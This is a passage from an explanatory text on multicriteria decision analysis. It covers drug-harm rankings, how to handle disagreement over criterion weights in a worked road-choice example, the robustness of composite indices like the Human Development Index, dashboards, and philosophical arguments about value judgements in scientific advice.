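Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected to using any single ranking to decide how the law should treat drugs. They argued that the harm a drug does depends on how people use it, what they combine it with and which policies are in force, and that a single number doesn't show these differences. Rolles and Measham (2011), in *Questioning the method and utility of ranking drug harms in drug policy*, argued that the scores mix the effects of a drug with the effects of banning it. Some of the crime connected with heroin, for instance, comes from its illegal market. Nutt and colleagues had already warned that legal status and availability affect many of the harms, and that the results might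 not apply in countries with different laws. Nutt replied to Caulkins and colleagues that an imperfect ranking was better than none.

The critics are right that a drug's total score can't determine its legal status, because that depends on what a change in the law would do. But the existing British classification also ranks drugs, without published scores or weights. An opponent of the 2010 ranking can name the criterion or weight she disputes and recalculate the totals.

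Later panels reached similar results. In *European rating of drug harms* (2015), van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues had 40 experts from across the European Union score the same 20 drugs on the same 16 criteria and set weights for the Union as a whole. Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 50. Alcohol also ranked as the most harmful drug overall in *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo and colleagues, 2019), followed by crystal methamphetamine, and in *The New Zealand drug harms ranking study* (Crossley and colleagues, 2023), ahead of methamphetamine and synthetic cannabinoids.

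The agreement is good evidence that alcohol's position does not depend on the opinions of one British panel on one day. It is weaker evidence for the choice of criteria, because the later panels used nearly the same list and Nutt co-authored both the European and the Australian studies.

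## Handling disagreement about the weights

The British drug panel settled on one set of weights in a day, but many groups never agree on one. Suppose a finance officer and a local resident are comparing roads A, B and C. The officer puts three quarters of the weight on cost, while the resident cares about injuries and journey time and hardly at all about cost.

| | Finance officer | Resident | Average |
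|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (cost, injuries, time) | 0.75, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.275, 0.325 |
| Total for A | 0.763 | 0.175 | 0.469 |
| Total for B | 0.083 | 0.575 | 0.329 |
| Total for C | 0.650 | 0.480 | 0.565 |
| Value of preventing one serious injury a year | £0.08m | £12.5m | £0.86m |
| Value of a minute | £0.44m | £15m | £1.35m |

He would build A and she would build B. If the planners average the two sets of weights, C comes first, although both people ranked it second.

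### A compromise, or a road nobody chose

C is arguably a fair compromise. Under the officer's weights, C scores 0.11 below A, while B scores 0.68 below A. Under the resident's weights, C scores 0.10 below B, while A scores 0.40 below B. C can also rank first when the two sides are unequal. In a committee of ten people who each hold one of these two views, the average weights put C first whenever two to seven members side with the officer.

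But C was nobody's first choice. The resident gives half her weight to injuries, yet C prevents the fewest. In the committee, seven out of ten members could want A and still get C. Nobody holds the average values either. The average of £0.86m per prevented injury is ten times the officer's figure and less than a tenth of the resident's.

Road C is a defensible choice because each person finds it nearly as good as their favourite, which the two separate rankings show without any averaging. The average weights are harder to defend, because a publisher who called them the community's values and applied them to the next set of roads would be using weights that both people reject.

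### What averaging can overrule

Averaging cannot overrule a unanimous preference. Let m people have weights w¹ to wᵐ, with the average w̄. An option's total under w̄ is the average of its totals under each person's weights, so the lead of option P over a rival Q is

V(P; w̄) − V(Q; w̄) = (1/m) × Σ [V(P; wʲ) − V(Q; wʲ)], summed over the m people.

If everyone puts P first, every bracket is zero or more for any rival Q. The sum is then zero or more, so P also comes first under the average weights. The same argument applies to any pair that everyone ranks the same way, even if some people count for more than others. It also works for a geometric mean, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is a weighted sum. It doesn't apply to the road example, because the officer and the resident disagree about all three pairs.

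The proof assumes that everyone uses the same value scores. Suppose two people compare roads P and Q on landscape and noise, and both give Q 0.6 on each. The first person gives P 1 for landscape and 0 for noise, and puts 0.9 of the weight on landscape. The second gives P 0 for landscape and 1 for noise, and puts 0.9 of the weight on noise. Both get a total of 0.9 for P and prefer it to Q. An analyst who averages the scores and the weights separately gets 0.5 for P and 0.6 for Q, and recommends Q, which neither person prefers. Averaging the two totals would keep P first, but the two people agree only because they hold opposite beliefs about P, so it would be better to settle the facts first.

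Averaging also implicitly compares people's losses. If the planners build C, the officer and the resident lose about the same in scores. In money, at the prices their own weights imply, the officer loses £1.5m from getting C instead of A, and the resident loses £19m from getting C instead of B, because she cares so little about cost. Making everyone's weights sum to 1 is a decision about how much one person's loss counts against another's.

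That decision depends on the scales. Suppose the cost scale becomes £40m wide instead of £10m, and both people convert their weights correctly. Their prices and rankings stay the same, but the average of the new weights implies a value of £2.05m per prevented injury instead of £0.86m. If the cost scale is more than about £120m wide, the average puts B first. Widening the scale weakens the officer's influence because most of his weight is on cost. Averaging the two people's prices directly also puts B first. Munda (2003) questions in *Multicriteria Assessment* whether average weights mean anything, and argues that weighting criteria amounts to weighting groups in society.

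### Discussing until the group agrees

Some disagreements disappear when people see what their weights imply. The resident's weights imply that one minute is worth £15m, which is more than the whole cost of C. If she raises her cost weight to 0.2, keeping the other two in proportion, C becomes her first choice. The officer may be just as surprised to learn that he would pay only £83,000 to prevent one serious injury a year. Unlike averaging, this kind of discussion may lead to weights that people accept.

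Readers of the final report can't tell from one agreed set of weights whether everyone was persuaded or some participants gave up. Munda warns that powerful participants can sway a focus group, and that such groups are never a representative sample of the population.

*The Cooke Method* (2010), published by Resources, describes a similar worry about questions of fact. Risk consultant Willy Aspinall thinks that forcing experts to agree about volcanoes or earthquakes can be counterproductive. An analyst can at least test experts on factual questions with known answers and rely more on those who do well, but no such test exists for the resident's weights. A group that reaches agreement should therefore publish both the agreed weights and those its members wrote down before the discussion.

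### One ranking for each viewpoint

If a group can't agree on weights, the Department for Communities and Local Government suggests continuing the analysis with two or more sets, because people can sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on weights. For the roads, the planners would publish the order A, C, B for the officer's weights and B, C, A for the resident's, so readers can see that C is second in both.

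Andy Stirling and a colleague, Mayer, took this further in the 1990s with a method called multicriteria mapping, which the department's manual describes. They chose twelve people who knew the debate over genetically modified (GM) crops and held very different views. Each person spent two to three hours alone with a researcher, comparing six ways of growing oilseed rape, including organic farming and GM crops under various rules. Nine participants added a total of 17 options. Each participant chose their own criteria, gave each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and set their own weights.

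Large changes to the weights or the scores had little effect on each person's ranking. The choice and definition of the criteria mattered much more. An organic option did fairly well from most points of view, while intensive farming without GM crops often ranked poorly. So the method can find an option like C, which may be nobody's favourite but is acceptable to many. Lahdelma and Salminen use their acceptability analysis to look for such compromises without asking anyone for weights.

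However, twelve rankings are a lot to read, and readers have to work out which of the twelve people they most resemble. The rankings also don't show how common each view is. If a publisher prints one ranking for industry and one for campaigners, readers may assume that each represents the views of half the public.

### Only the comparisons that hold

A publisher can also report only the comparisons on which all the weights agree. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, start with a set W of weights that somebody might reasonably hold. Option P ranks above Q only if

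V(P; w) ≥ V(Q; w) for every w in W.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. If W contains every possible set of weights, the rule is equivalent to dominance. A smaller W leaves fewer pairs undecided. If W consists of several people's weights and all mixtures of them, then by the proof above the analyst needs to check only the people's own weights.

This rule does not help the officer and the resident choose among A, B and C. But suppose the planners add scheme E, the balanced road that no weights can put first. His weights give C a score of 0.65 and E 0.39, and hers give C 0.48 and E 0.36. Both prefer C, although E prevents more injuries, so the planners can drop E without settling the disagreement over A, B and C.

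If there is already an official set of weights, the analyst can ask how much of it could be wrong. Foster and colleagues mix the official weights with any others whatever, and find the largest share the others can have before the order of two options could change:

r = lead under the official weights ÷ (that lead + the largest lead the other option could have).

One option's lead over another is always largest when all the weight is on a single attribute. At the average weights, C leads A by 0.096. A's best attribute against C is cost, where A leads by 0.4, so r is 0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.4), or 19%. It is also 19% for C against B. C therefore stays first whatever weights outsiders prefer, as long as they control no more than about 19% of the total.

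In the 2004 Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead on health, education and income, so no weights could reverse the order. Canada overtakes Ireland if health gains 0.10 of the total weight, taken equally from education and income. In an earlier version of their paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found that about 70% of the 15,576 comparisons between countries held under every possible set of weights. Only four of the 45 comparisons among the top ten countries did.

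With more components, very few comparisons hold under all weights. The share was 6.5% in an index of economic freedom with ten components and 1.5% in a ten-component version of an environmental index. Partial orders are better for separating groups of countries than for showing which country came first, which most people look for in a ranking but partial orders usually can't show.

Limits on the weights can recover some of the lost comparisons. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, assume that people can agree on a minimum and a maximum for each weight, even if they can't agree on the weight itself. Suppose the officer and the resident accept that every weight on the roads should lie between 0.25 and 0.4. The weights that meet these limits form a region with six corners. C comes first at all six, so it comes first everywhere inside.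 Only the order of A and B remains undecided. But neither person's own weights lie within the limits, so both had to give them up to reach this result.

The same test applies to claims of progress. Many countries' scores on the Human Development Index rose between 1980 and 2013, but Seth and McGillivray (2016) report in a working paper that more than two-thirds of the improvements did not hold under at least one of the alternative sets of weights they selected.

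### No total at all

A dashboard shows the separate results without adding them up. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a group to recommend measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP), and in May 2026 it published its report, *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026). The United Nations' announcement of the report (2026) describes a dashboard of 31 indicators for use alongside GDP. Governments disagree about which headline numbers, if any, should accompany it. Some participants in the talks want none, some want a few, and others want a single composite index (United Nations, 2026).

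The dashboard is a sensible starting point for a diplomatic body, because countries can agree to measure 31 things without agreeing on how much weight each deserves. It also shows things a total would hide, such as incomes rising while air quality worsens. But readers have to do the weighting themselves, and few people can keep 31 figures in mind. A government can nearly always find some indicators that improved and put those in its press release. The dashboard also still contains value judgements, since it gives no weight to anything outside the 31 indicators.

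A dashboard, like the toaster table in *Which?*, suits readers who face different choices. The planners could also publish the three roads' results without a total, but whoever picked the road would then weight those results in private.

### Who may set the weights

One common answer is that analysts should supply the facts and leave the weights to people who are accountable for the decision. Edwards divided the work this way. The division suits a democracy because voters can remove a minister who undervalues safety but not her analyst. For public decisions, the Department for Communities and Local Government suggests that weights should reflect the informed preferences of people as a whole, as far as these can be measured and averaged.

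Munda agrees that decision-makers must not use public participation to escape responsibility, but he doesn't think participants should supply the weights. He gives the example of a development project that threatens an indigenous community in the Amazon that has little outside contact. Inviting its members to a focus group, he suggests, matters less than considering what the project would do to their survival. He would instead derive weights from ethical positions. Someone who gives priority to economic development would weight the economy heavily, someone who takes a precautionary view would weight the environment heavily, and someone who gives priority to sustainability might use equal weights. This protects people who don't take part, but somebody still has to turn each principle into numbers.

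A deeper philosophical objection is that the analyst's part of the work is not free of values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

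The obvious reply to Rudner is that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do. He answers that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the same problem returns. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a scientist can give "about 85%" as her best estimate without having decided, given the consequences, that it is safe to treat the figure as certain. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the criticism of Rudner but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by relaxing his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results.

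Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, has a better answer, because she looks at decisions that scientists make before there is any probability to report, such as which methods to use, how to classify unclear data and how to interpret the results. Errors in these decisions have consequences for other people. Her example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, where researchers who use a stricter standard of statistical significance will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. Douglas points out that the people who use science never see most of these choices, so they cannot weigh the consequences themselves, as philosophers such as Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought they should.

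The planners face the same problem. At the planner's prices of £2m for a prevented injury and £1m for a minute, B beats A only if it prevents at least 8.5 injuries a year. Suppose B's estimate of 10 includes two from a new type of crossing that probably works but has little evidence behind it. If the analyst leaves out effects that aren't firmly established, B's figure drops to 8 and A wins, even though the weights haven't changed.

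The choice of attributes is also a value judgement, and an opponent can't dismiss it as made before the science starts, because the chosen attributes are part of the result. Rudner did not rely on the fact that scientists choose which problems to study, because that choice is open to this objection. In the GM crop study, the choice of attributes influenced the rankings more than the weights did.

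Rudner and Douglas argue convincingly that analysts make value judgements, but it doesn't follow that analysts should also set the price of an injury, or that any conclusion is as good as another. Douglas holds that values should affect how much evidence we ask for but are never evidence themselves. Rudner thought objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and the ones they could have made. For the roads, this means that the minister sets the prices, and the analyst tells her about the crossing and reports the result both ways.

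### Advice that depends on stated values

Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, argues that experts should routinely give advice in this form. The advice should be plural, setting out several reasonable interpretations, and conditional, stating the assumptions and values on which each depends. He says a single recommendation is easier for politicians to manipulate. He collected 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, but together their ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies, so a minister could find a study to justify almost any policy.

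Some object that decision-makers need an answer. When Stirling presented the GM crop results, several civil servants told him that findings in this form would be "absolutely no use" in policy-making. The manual for UK officials also warns against treating such maps as direct support for a decision. Stirling replies that the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, received the results very favourably, and that the obstacle was the people around her. This is one minister's reaction, as told by one of the researchers, so it shows only that some politicians can use such advice. A later GM review in 2003, which also reported differing views, was described as "neither a red nor a green light". Stirling thought it helped supporters and critics to work together, but a minister deciding whether to grant a licence might well have wanted a clear yes or no.

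His better example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. It publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons, but still sets one interest rate because the members vote. Advisers can publish their disagreements without preventing a decision, as long as there is a rule for who decides. Without such a rule, conditional advice can become an excuse for delay, or let the minister pick whichever version suits her.

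Conditional advice can also be short. Taking the value of a minute saved as £1m, the planners could tell the minister to build C if she values preventing one serious injury a year at less than £1m, A if she values it at between £1m and £1.5m, and B if she values it at more. She has to supply only that one value, and anyone who disagrees with her choice of road can ask her what it was.
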